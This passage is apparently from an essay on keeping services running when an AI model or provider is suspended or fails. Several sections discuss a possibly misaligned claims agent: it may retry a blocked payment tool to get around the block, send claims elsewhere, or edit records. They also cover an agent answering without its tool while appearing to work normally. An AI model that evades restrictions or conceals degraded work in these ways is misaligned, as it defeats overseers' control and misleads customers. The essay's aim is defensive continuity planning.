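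To restrict the insurer's agent, staff have to revoke its credentials in the payment system, because an instruction not to pay relies on the model obeying it. They should also cut its internet access, since an agent that can read claims could otherwise send them elsewhere. Then they should remove the payment tool from the agent's tool list. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), agents whose connections to outside tools failed treated every failure as temporary and retried with small variations. An agent that still has the payment tool on its list may do the same, and investigators would struggle to tell whether it was just retrying or trying to get around the block.

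A bad draft can still do harm if an adjuster approves it. Adjusters get through 600 claims a day only because they rely on the agent's summaries. If they have reason to distrust the summaries, they need to read the original documents, and their pace falls back towards the 200 a day they could decide without the agent. An insurer that plans on 600 a day is therefore still relying on the model it is restricting.

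An independent check on the model's actions helps here. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) recommend that systems adjust their reliance on a language model as evidence of its performance accumulates. They add that some errors matter even when rare, and that an independently verified mechanism can prevent those errors from taking effect. The solar telescope's mechanism validates every command before execution, even when the model's output looks plausible. The insurer's payment system could refuse any sum above the policy limit or any bank account that the customer has not confirmed. Such a check catches only the errors its designers foresaw. It would miss a wrongful refusal of a valid claim, for instance, because no money moves.

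### Modes that go stale

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks, which it defines as different mechanisms for achieving the same result. Fallbacks rarely run, so their faults can stay hidden for years, and they start when the rest of the system is already having problems.

Amazon gives the example of an outage around 2001. Its website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and each web server kept a cache of recent answers to reduce the load on the supply-chain database. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the servers' queries locked up the database. This took down the whole website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would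 have lost only the shipping speeds.

The insurer could make the same mistake by sending every claim to its adjusters the moment the agent stops. Amazon's preferred remedy, making the main system more reliable, is of little use against a suspension, because a customer's engineering can't stop a government from withdrawing a model. Amazon's advice to run an essential fallback as often as possible in production fits better. The insurer could let its rules settle the 300 simple claims every day and give the agent only the rest. It would then find a broken rule within hours and pay for fewer calls to the model.

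A reduced service needs regular drills. Meta regularly tests the switches that turn off features on small groups of users, and each quarter it briefly turns the features off for everyone. It also rehearses emergencies with the staff who would handle them. Meza and colleagues found that a switch's effect changes as the surrounding software changes, and that engineers then have to investigate by hand. The tests also affect customers. In one product, turning off every feature at the most severe level reduced the time people spent in the app by 11%.

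### Reductions that nobody notices

A reduced service can also fail without producing an error. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, one agent had to convert units with a tool but answered from memory without calling it. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The conversions were correct, but the same behavior would be dangerous at the insurer. If the policy database became unreachable, an agent could describe what home insurance usually covers, and the customer couldn't tell that it had never opened the policy. Another agent in the tests handled the problem better by telling the user that its map search was unavailable and suggesting alternatives.

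Thoughtworks points out that ordinary monitoring, which tracks uptime and response speed, often misses a decline in the quality of a model's answers. Google recommends an alert when too many servers enter a degraded mode. The insurer could also record which mode produced each decision. If it later discovered that its rules had refused valid claims for a fortnight, it could find those customers and pay them.

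Whether it matters that users aren't told about a fallback depends on the service. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game that shows generic hints when its language model fails. Its developers say players may not even notice, which is a success in a game. But a claimant who receives a generic answer about flood cover may spend money because of it.

### Services that reduce badly

The word game remains fully playable without its model because its developers made the model an optional improvement. *Web World Models* (2025) proposes a similar division for virtual worlds, in which ordinary code controls how the world behaves and a language model supplies the descriptions. When the model is too slow or unavailable, the system falls back to stored text and then to ready-made templates, and the world stays consistent. An organisation that wants to be able to run a reduced service later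 has to design its core functions to work without the model from the start.

*JW-ASTClaw* claims that its telescope can never become less capable than it was under the earlier automation. That holds as long as the old software is still installed and working. An insurer that dismantled its rules engine when it adopted an agent has no earlier system to fall back on.

Some work can barely continue without the model. If agents write most of a company's software, templates can't replace them, so the company can only do less or bring in people. In other work, a worse answer does more harm than no answer at all. A clinic that uses a model to sort patients by urgency might do better to send everyone to a nurse than to use an older model that misses more emergencies.

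A reduced service also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Meta's switches turn off features that users can do without for a short period, but a suspension may last for months. An insurer can safely postpone its fraud reviews for two days, but dishonest claimants will find out if it postpones them for three months. Each reduced mode therefore needs an expiry date, after which the insurer has to bring in another model or more people.

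## The case for people taking over, and for limiting what is delegated

A reduced service that lasts for months eventually needs more people, and some would plan for people to take over from the start. The case for this is strongest when a developer suspects that its model is misaligned, because rival models may have the same flaw. An insurer's human adjusters did not learn their job through any developer's training methods, and no provider or export order can withdraw them.

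People make many mistakes, but each one usually affects only a single file. In the earlier arithmetic, replacing a model that had a 5% chance of causing a £10 million loss with a rival provider's model was worth up to £250,000. If adjusters had only a 0.5% chance of causing the same loss, say by fraud, switching to them would be worth up to £450,000.

People can also handle cases that no rule covers. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed staff at an English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks in 2016. Surgeons could not count on getting blood quickly, so they started the day with operations that did not need any and used the time to find blood for the rest. When test results were missing, they relied on older results or other tests. A program with fixed rules would probably have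 stopped at the first missing result.

An organisation can hold people responsible for their decisions. A claimant can ask an adjuster to explain a refusal, and the adjuster can reconsider it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that responsibility "still needs trained bearers", meaning people and institutions able to answer for what delegated systems do. After a model is suspended for misalignment, a person who understands the work also has to decide which of its past decisions should stand.

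### What a human fallback requires

Many continuity plans name "manual processing" as the fallback but give no further detail. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper from Oxford's computer science department, Shelby (2026) argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". He calls the fallback fictional if the organisation has dismantled its manual process or let it deteriorate.

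Shelby gives the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The firm is safe as long as its contact centre could take the full load. But it may be tempted to shrink the centre, because each cut saves money and does no visible harm until the assistant stops. The number of staff is only part of the problem. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that in a real emergency the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere. An insurer's most experienced adjusters would have to decide the hardest claims, train helpers and review the suspended model's work in the same week, so the plan should assign these tasks in advance.

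Staff need procedures that match the current rules. An insurer that changes its flood cover may update the model's instructions but forget the staff manual, because nobody has opened it for a year. The easiest protection is to keep one set of rules in plain language and derive both the instructions and the manual from it.

They also need to reach the records without the model. If adjusters find documents by asking the model for them, they may not know where the documents are. Some hospitals keep a second way to reach records when their main system is down. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes a London intensive care unit that kept offline charts, which staff could open on any networked computer or, if the network failed, print from designated machines. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information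 system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut its main system for 90 minutes at night. During that time, 260 people looked up records in a separate emergency program, and doctors issued 22 prescriptions through another. Each prescription took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out.

A misaligned agent might have altered the records it worked on, so a backup that the agent could edit is of limited use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes letting individuals keep copies of their critical medical and financial records in a "vault" that the agent cannot access. An insurer could do the same with its claims files and compare the copies with the working files when it reviews the agent's work.

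Authority to approve payments is easy to forget because arranging it beforehand takes so little effort. If the agent could approve payments of up to £5,000 and adjusters can approve only £1,000, a suspension sends most of the work to a few managers. The insurer should decide which limits rise in an emergency and set up the matching permissions in the payment system.

The last requirement is practice, since people lose skills they do not use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers staff who check software changes using an automated analysis service. To rely on them when the service is down, their employer needs evidence that they can recognise the relevant errors unaided, and that this ability will last until training or outside help takes effect. Improving the automated checker can leave staff less able to take over. As the checker improves, extra human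 skill prevents fewer errors while it is working, so an employer that looks only at ordinary days sees less reason to pay for that skill.

### How a backlog grows and shrinks

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 10,000 cases a day. A model decides nearly all of them, and the office's 50 staff can process 1,000 a day by hand. Then the provider suspends the model for 18 days.

During an 18-day suspension, 9,000 cases go undecided each day, so the backlog reaches 162,000. When the model returns, the office can process 12,000 cases a day, but 10,000 new ones still arrive. The backlog therefore shrinks by 2,000 a day and takes another 81 days to clear, so the disruption lasts 99 days in total.

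In general, if *a* cases arrive each day, staff can process *h*, the suspension lasts *d* days and the restored service can process *r*, the time needed to clear the backlog is

(*a* − *h*)*d* / (*r* − *a*).

Doubling the staff to 100 cuts the 81 days only to 72. Raising the restored capacity from 12,000 to 14,000 cuts them to about 40, so a contract that lets the office buy extra capacity after a suspension may help more than another 50 people. But after a suspension for misalignment, the office would probably bring the model back gradually, and the backlog would keep growing until the model and staff together could process more than 10,000 cases a day.

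Now suppose that 800 of each day's cases are urgent, such as a family with no money for food. Triage means sorting cases by urgency and taking the urgent ones first. It leaves the backlog the same size but changes who is in it:

| After 18 days | In order of arrival | Urgent cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases decided | 1,440 | 14,400 |
| Other cases decided | 16,560 | 3,600 |
| Urgent cases waiting | 12,960 | 0 |
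| All cases waiting | 162,000 | 162,000 |

If the office takes cases in the order they arrive, an urgent case that comes in at the end of the second day waits about 16 days. With triage, staff decide it the same day and still have time for 200 other cases.

This works only if sorting is quick. If each person decides 20 cases in an eight-hour day, the 800 urgent cases occupy 40 of the 50 staff. The other ten have 80 hours between them to sort 10,000 cases, or about 29 seconds per case, with no time left to decide any. If sorting takes a full minute per case, it occupies 21 people, and the remaining 29 can decide only 580 urgent cases. The office therefore needs a question on its form that sorts the cases, like the one on the insurer's form.

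Cases that can wait today may become urgent later. If 1% of the waiting cases become urgent each day, staff will have more urgent work than they can handle by the third day, when the backlog passes 20,000.

If the model is suspended for misalignment, the office also has to review its past work. Checking 5% of the model's decisions from the previous 30 days means reading 15,000 files. Triage leaves time for 200 cases a day, so if the office uses only that time and a review takes as long as a decision, the check would take 75 days.

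### What happened when hospitals went back to paper

The best evidence on people taking over from computers comes from hospitals, where record systems fail fairly often and researchers can measure what happens to patients.

The pathology system that Scantlebury and colleagues studied normally handled about 2,000 samples a day. The laboratory had relied on computers for 30 years and could not keep up on paper when the system failed. The hospital had no agreed plan for a crisis and at first underestimated how long the failure would last. It then told clinicians to request only urgent tests, prioritised areas such as the emergency department, and postponed planned operations that might need blood unless they were life-saving. Extra staff were slow to arrive because the work is specialised, but they relieved the wards considerably once they did.

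A formal review found that the failure had harmed nobody, but it relied on incidents that staff had reported. The interviews were less reassuring. A consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment after the usual computer checks on samples lapsed. Junior doctors said they probably gave some patients fluids they did not need, because they could not see whether an abnormal result was normal for that person. Senior doctors were mostly untroubled, and several said they had trained before such large batteries of tests existed. The study interviewed only 16 people, so it can describe how the hospital coped but cannot measure how often it made mistakes.

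Larger studies measure how much work hospitals lose. *When all computers shut down* describes a cyberattack that disabled every computer system in a teaching hospital. The numbers of births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits stayed fairly steady, but surgery, emergency visits and bed occupancy fell sharply in the first week. Activity grew again from the second week, rising 30% when patient records and the laboratory system returned and 50% when the image archive did. The losses can also be small. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that hospitals directly infected in the 2017 attack admitted about 6% fewer patients a day.

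*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's systems and demand payment. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. The most worrying result is that in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began.

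*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compares 163 American hospitals hit by 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021 with other hospitals in the same states. Its estimates are less certain than the published figures suggest. In one of its two comparisons, the increase in deaths was 0.77 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so the attacks may have hastened some of the deaths in hospital rather than added to the total.

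*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies, including some that measured effects on care other than deaths. In one, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% after it. In another, a cancer service lost 41% of its outpatient visits and, at first, 63% of its drug-infusion visits. It rationed chemotherapy in tiers, giving priority to patients whose organs were at risk or whose pain was growing. Most of the 59 studies are descriptive, so the review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Delays can also be modest. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which patients exposed to record-system downtime spent 10% longer in the operating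 room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

### How far the hospital evidence carries over

A hospital that loses its records still has its doctors and nurses. McGlave and colleagues found that clinical staffing did not change at the attacked hospitals, yet they treated about a fifth fewer patients for a week. An organisation that loses an AI model may lose most of its labour, as in the invented benefits office, which loses 90% of its capacity. The pathology laboratory is the closest parallel because its computers handled a volume of work that people could not. It got through three weeks, slightly longer than the Fable 5 suspension, by doing only urgent work.

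McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near an attacked one took in most of the displaced patients, with no rise in deaths among their own patients. But Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, counted 7,039 visits to two nearby emergency departments during a month-long attack and the recovery, up from 6,114 in the period before. Waits grew longer, and more patients left without being seen.

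When a provider suspends a model, all its customers lose it at the same time. Something similar happened to hospitals in 2024, when widely used security software from CrowdStrike failed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* identified interruptions at 759 hospitals. Organisations that plan to hire temporary staff when a model is suspended should expect to compete with other customers for them.

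In other respects, the hospital figures overstate the danger of suspending a model. Ransomware can disable telephones, patient monitors and drug dispensing along with the records, whereas suspending a model leaves all of these working. The rise in deaths therefore cannot be used to estimate what would happen at a clinic that lost only its AI triage tool. In most organisations, moreover, a delay costs money or causes worry but does not lead to deaths.

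The experience with senior and junior doctors probably carries over best to the suspension of a model. The consultants coped because they had once worked without the tests, but an organisation whose staff all joined after the model arrived has nobody with comparable experience.

### Whether to limit what is delegated

Some people also conclude that an organisation should not delegate work its people could not take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. An organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to stop a model, but leave it running because it has no workable alternative.

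Waiting until a suspension to rebuild staff's capacity to do the work is a poor plan. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that organisations often expect their old capabilities to return when they remove an AI system. They may instead lack skilled staff, knowledge that nobody wrote down, and confidence in their own judgement.

Taken literally, the limit is very expensive. To take back all 10,000 cases a day, the benefits office would need 500 staff instead of 50. At £40,000 each, the other 450 would cost £18 million a year. If they prevented one backlog of 162,000 cases every year, the cost would be £111 per case. With one suspension every three years, it would be £333, which is more than most people would pay to avoid a few weeks' delay in a routine decision. The public may also wait longer on ordinary days, because an office that delegates less may decide cases more slowly. *The Silent Cost of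 Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that employers in high-risk fields schedule regular practice without AI. It acknowledges that maintaining human ability has a real cost, but argues that this is justified because it keeps human control meaningful.

The usual reply is that an organisation needs only a small reserve for urgent work. *The Law of Stop* proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities sustain a defined minimum during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, with the level varying by sector. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, uses a similar idea, the "minimum viable company", to mean the assets and services that must be restored for operations to continue. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) likewise argues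 that people can give up some functions with little consequence, but must remain able to perform those they are expected to supervise, contest or recover.

This reply is convincing for the benefits office. Its 50 staff can already decide all 800 urgent cases, so the reserve costs little beyond practice and a better application form. But this depends on few cases being urgent. If 3,000 were urgent, the office would need 150 staff, or another £4 million a year. And if a bank uses a model to check card payments for fraud, almost every case is urgent and a small reserve is of no use. There, fixed rules make a better reserve than people, and Shelby suggests maintaining a set of them.

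A small reserve protects the urgent cases, but it doesn't remove the pressure to restore a suspect model too early. The benefits office still adds 9,000 people a day to its queue, so each day its managers have a stronger reason to turn the model back on before investigators have finished. If they would give in after ten days, the office can sustain a suspension of only ten days, even if its plan allows for longer. An organisation that expects investigations to take longer than it can sustain a suspension should keep a larger reserve or delegate less.

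An organization can also limit what the model does instead of how much it does. *The Law of Stop* recommends restricting what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect, but only where the potential harm justifies the delay. The benefits office could hold unusually large payments for a day so that staff could cancel them after a suspension. This would cost far less than 450 salaries, but it would not reduce the backlog.

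The office could apply the broader limit in stages. Before giving the model another tenth of the work, it would have its staff handle a full day's urgent cases without the model. If they could not finish, it would hire and train more people or leave that tenth with its current staff.

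## Whether other providers are available when one stops

Limiting what models do is expensive, so most organisations will still fall back on another provider's model for most of the work. That provider must be running when the usual one stops, be legal for the organisation to use, and have capacity for the extra requests. In 2026 several providers stopped, or threatened to stop, for unrelated reasons. Customers could usually switch to another provider, but on one morning in September many could not.

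### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

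In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a log from a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The model stopped replying at 9:59 p.m. in Washington, almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in London, less than five hours after the order. The script received error code 404, which normally means that the requested item does not exist, and a message recommending Opus 4.8. A gateway set to fail over only after timeouts and server errors would have passed that error to the application.

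Anthropic's other models kept working, so the nearest fallback came from the same company. On the first night, however, nobody outside the government could be sure those models would stay available, because the letter had not explained the concern. Rival models could reproduce the reported behaviour, so an order that applied the same test to every company might have removed them too.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were promised only that it would follow as quickly as possible. The new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked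 requests now go to Opus 4.8, so it remains the fallback for some work even though the suspension has ended.

*「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない* (石川, 2026), an article for a Japanese technology site, concluded that many companies probably felt no immediate effect because the model had been on sale for only about three days. The exceptions may have included companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model, a set-up that Greenberg Traurig singled out as especially exposed. The episode shows that alternatives can remain available after a legal order, but not whether they could handle full demand.

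### An order against one provider

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models at once, but he allowed six months for the Defense Department and others already using them. Anthropic had refused to let customers use the models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, as Fortune (2026) reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic should use the six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

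OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department as the government was barring Anthropic, so another provider was available. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the terms. But Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that replacing Anthropic's tools might take several months or longer. Hegseth did not explain why Anthropic, which he had called a security risk, could stay on classified networks for another six months, but presumably the department needed the models until it had moved the work elsewhere.

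The courts then split over the two legal designations behind the ban. In August a federal court in California struck down one. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that contractors don't have to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. It gives the department's deadline for ending all its activities with Anthropic as 30 September, seven months after the original order. By mid-November Anthropic was challenging the appeals ruling, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors who relied on Anthropic's models still faced disruption.

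Throughout this period, companies with no government work could buy the same models as before. A provider's availability can therefore depend on the customer and the contract. A defence contractor that normally uses an OpenAI model and keeps Claude in reserve might be unable to use Claude for Pentagon work during an OpenAI outage, even if Claude is working normally. The contractor's list of fallbacks should record which contracts each model may be used for, and someone has to update it after every ruling.

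A European insurer with two American providers would also lose both if the US government barred foreigners from all frontier models. Forrester warned against simply exchanging one country's suppliers for another's, but according to 石川, it also suggested testing a provider from another region as a backup to an American one. The backup protects the insurer only if its regulators accept the foreign model and the insurer has checked where its customers' data would go.

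### The Cursor cut-off that did not happen

OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose to cancel because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but would supply no future models during the notice period.

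Cursor's users would still have had plenty of models to choose from, whereas a tool built entirely on OpenAI's models would have stopped working. Cursor already offered several companies' models, and developers could still have reached OpenAI's through their own accounts, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of user traffic. He had an interest in making the loss sound small, but if the figure is about right, most of the work was already running on other models.

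On 12 November itself, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

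A company that ignored the deadline would have lost nothing, but it could not have known that in time. If it needed four weeks to change models, it had to begin by 15 October. If the work costs £100,000 and each week without a model costs another £100,000, beginning on time costs £100,000 whatever the provider does. Waiting costs nothing if the provider relents and £500,000 if it goes ahead (£100,000 for the work and £400,000 for four weeks without a model), so beginning on time is cheaper on average once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 20%. Providers do sometimes go ahead, as when Anthropic blocked Windsurf, another coding tool, from its models in June 2025 after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy it.

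The EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but they do not protect customers whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). How much notice those customers get depends on their contract. Cursor got eleven weeks, less than half the six months that OpenAI usually gives before it retires a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI does not redirect requests for a retired model, so a customer who has not changed the model's name by the shutdown date gets an error. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the model they came from.

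### Three providers on one morning

In each of these cases, one company's models became unavailable, or nearly did, while its rivals carried on. On 3 September OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the SpaceX business behind the chatbot Grok, all had trouble at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives most of the times, in Pacific time:

| Provider | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
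|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issues |
| xAI | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | About 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | A routing error |

All three had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status page of Duke University's technology office, shows that both Claude and OpenAI's services, which the university offers to its staff and students, had problems that morning. The university had a second provider, as some advocate, but this did not help.

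SpaceX has confirmed the Memphis outage and apologised to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It did not name these partners, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). One such company is Anthropic, which agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis.

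The Memphis outage therefore probably also caused the trouble at Anthropic, but neither company has said so. However, if Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, and SpaceX did not say which machines failed or whether they share power or network connections with Anthropic's. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its notice mentioned errors on three models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so some customers may have been able to switch to a different Claude model.

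OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the others. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error and has not published traffic figures that would show a rush. Such an error can occur while engineers are redirecting unusual traffic or when traffic is normal. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* found that none of the companies had linked the incidents.

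No one has found a fault further upstream either. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no trouble with their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said its services were normal. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports finding no incident in Google's records. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers cannot judge how likely such a failure is to recur.

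### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 43.8 of the year's 8,760 hours. If a second provider is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now let a tenth of each provider's downtime come from a common cause, such as a data centre that both use. They are then down together for all of that tenth, or 4.38 hours. The other nine-tenths still overlap occasionally by chance, which adds about 11 minutes. The total is roughly 4.6 hours, or 21 times the figure for independent providers. In general, if each provider is down for a fraction *u* of the time and a share *β* of that has a common cause, both are down for a fraction

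*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)².

The first term soon dominates:

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two providers down together, per year | Three providers down together, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.5% | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours | 22 hours |

The last column assumes that the common cause stops all three providers. In that case, adding a third provider to a pair that share a tenth of their downtime cuts the time without service by about 11 minutes a year. Replacing one of the pair with a provider that shares only a twentieth cuts it by more than two hours. An organisation should therefore care more about how different its two providers are than about how many it has. Two providers that share a tenth of their downtime are still far better than one, because they avoid 39 of the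 44 hours without service.

The same figures help in judging whether the failures on 3 September were a coincidence. A provider that is down for 43.8 hours a year in two-hour outages has about 22 outages a year. Two such independent providers would be down together by chance about once every four and a half years, for an hour on average. The hour and a half of joint trouble on 3 September equals about seven years of their average joint downtime, but a typical overlap already accounts for four and a half years of it. So if Memphis accounts for both Grok's and Claude's failures, OpenAI's error could well have been a coincidence. Three unconnected failures at once would be much harder to believe.

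Customers can learn some of what two providers share by asking which data centres and clouds they use, but the answers change quickly. ChatAI's *SpaceX Signs Massive AI Infrastructure Agreement With Reflection AI* lists Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a developer of open models, as companies with computing agreements with SpaceX. It reports that either side can leave the Reflection deal at 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX therefore supplies computing to several developers it also competes with, and a dispute could cut off their capacity just as a power cut could. The harm to each developer would depend on how much other capacity it has.

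Two models from one company have even more in common. On 4 March an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued changes at once, which briefly reduced the capacity available to the company's models. OpenAI (2026) says errors and delays rose across several models for about 30 minutes. A customer whose fallback was another of the affected models might have gained nothing by switching.

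Average downtime is a poor guide to suspensions, which are rare and long. A 19-day suspension lasts 456 hours, as much as more than ten years of ordinary downtime at 99.5% availability. The chance that one decision removes both models is more useful. If two providers each have a 19-day suspension once a decade, and the suspensions are independent, they will overlap about once in a thousand years. If one in five suspensions instead applies to both providers, because a government bans a whole class of models or developers find the same flaw in each, the customer will lose both about once in fifty years. Nobody has enough experience to say whether one in five is realistic, but nearly all of the estimated risk depends on that guess.

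### When the gateway fails

A customer can also create a common cause of failure itself. Requests to both providers usually pass through one gateway, and if it stops, the customer can reach neither model. A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for 8.8 hours a year. Adding the 4.6 hours when both providers are down brings the total to more than 13 hours. If the gateway were only as reliable as a single provider, the customer would be paying for a second contract and have slightly more downtime than with one provider and no gateway.

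Attackers can also get in through the gateway, as they did with LiteLLM. Investigators have documented that attack as taking place on 24 March 2026, although Tech Trenches dates it to October. A criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the public index from which programmers download Python software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* says that these versions stole credentials and could install more malware. A researcher, Callum McMahon, raised the alarm after the code caused serious problems on his own machine. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) confirms the attack and adds that the index later quarantined the project. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) warned about both versions the day after the attack.

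A gateway is an attractive target because it often holds the keys to every provider its owner uses. After a theft, the owner has to cancel and replace them all, and until then neither the usual model nor its fallback is available. The insurer in the earlier examples can limit the damage by installing only versions of the gateway that it has already tested. It can also keep a separate key for the second provider where the gateway cannot read it, and a simple program that sends urgent claims to that provider directly. Staff should use this direct route occasionally, since an untested one may fail for the reasons that make Amazon distrust fallbacks.

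### Spare capacity that everyone plans to use

Even a working provider that shares nothing with the failed one may lack the spare capacity to replace it. If three providers can each serve 100 units of work and normally serve 80, then when one stops, the other two can take on only 40 of its 80 units. If two stop, as may have happened when Claude and Grok failed together, the third can take on only 20 of their 160 units. Three equal providers can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its capacity, and AI computers are too expensive for a company to willingly leave a third of them idle.

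No individual customer would discover this by testing. The insurer can successfully move all its claims to the second provider on a quiet day, because one insurer's claims are a tiny part of that provider's business. Thousands of other customers can run the same test on other days and get the same result. The moves would fail only if all the customers made them at once, as they would if the first provider suspended its models.

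Automatic failover makes the rush more sudden. Customers who switch by hand arrive over several hours, but gateways can redirect traffic within seconds, before the receiving provider has time to bring more machines into service. The provider then has to slow everyone down or turn some customers away, and it will probably protect its regular ones. Providers often cap each account's requests based on past spending, so a company that opened an account for emergencies and never used it would have one of the lowest limits.

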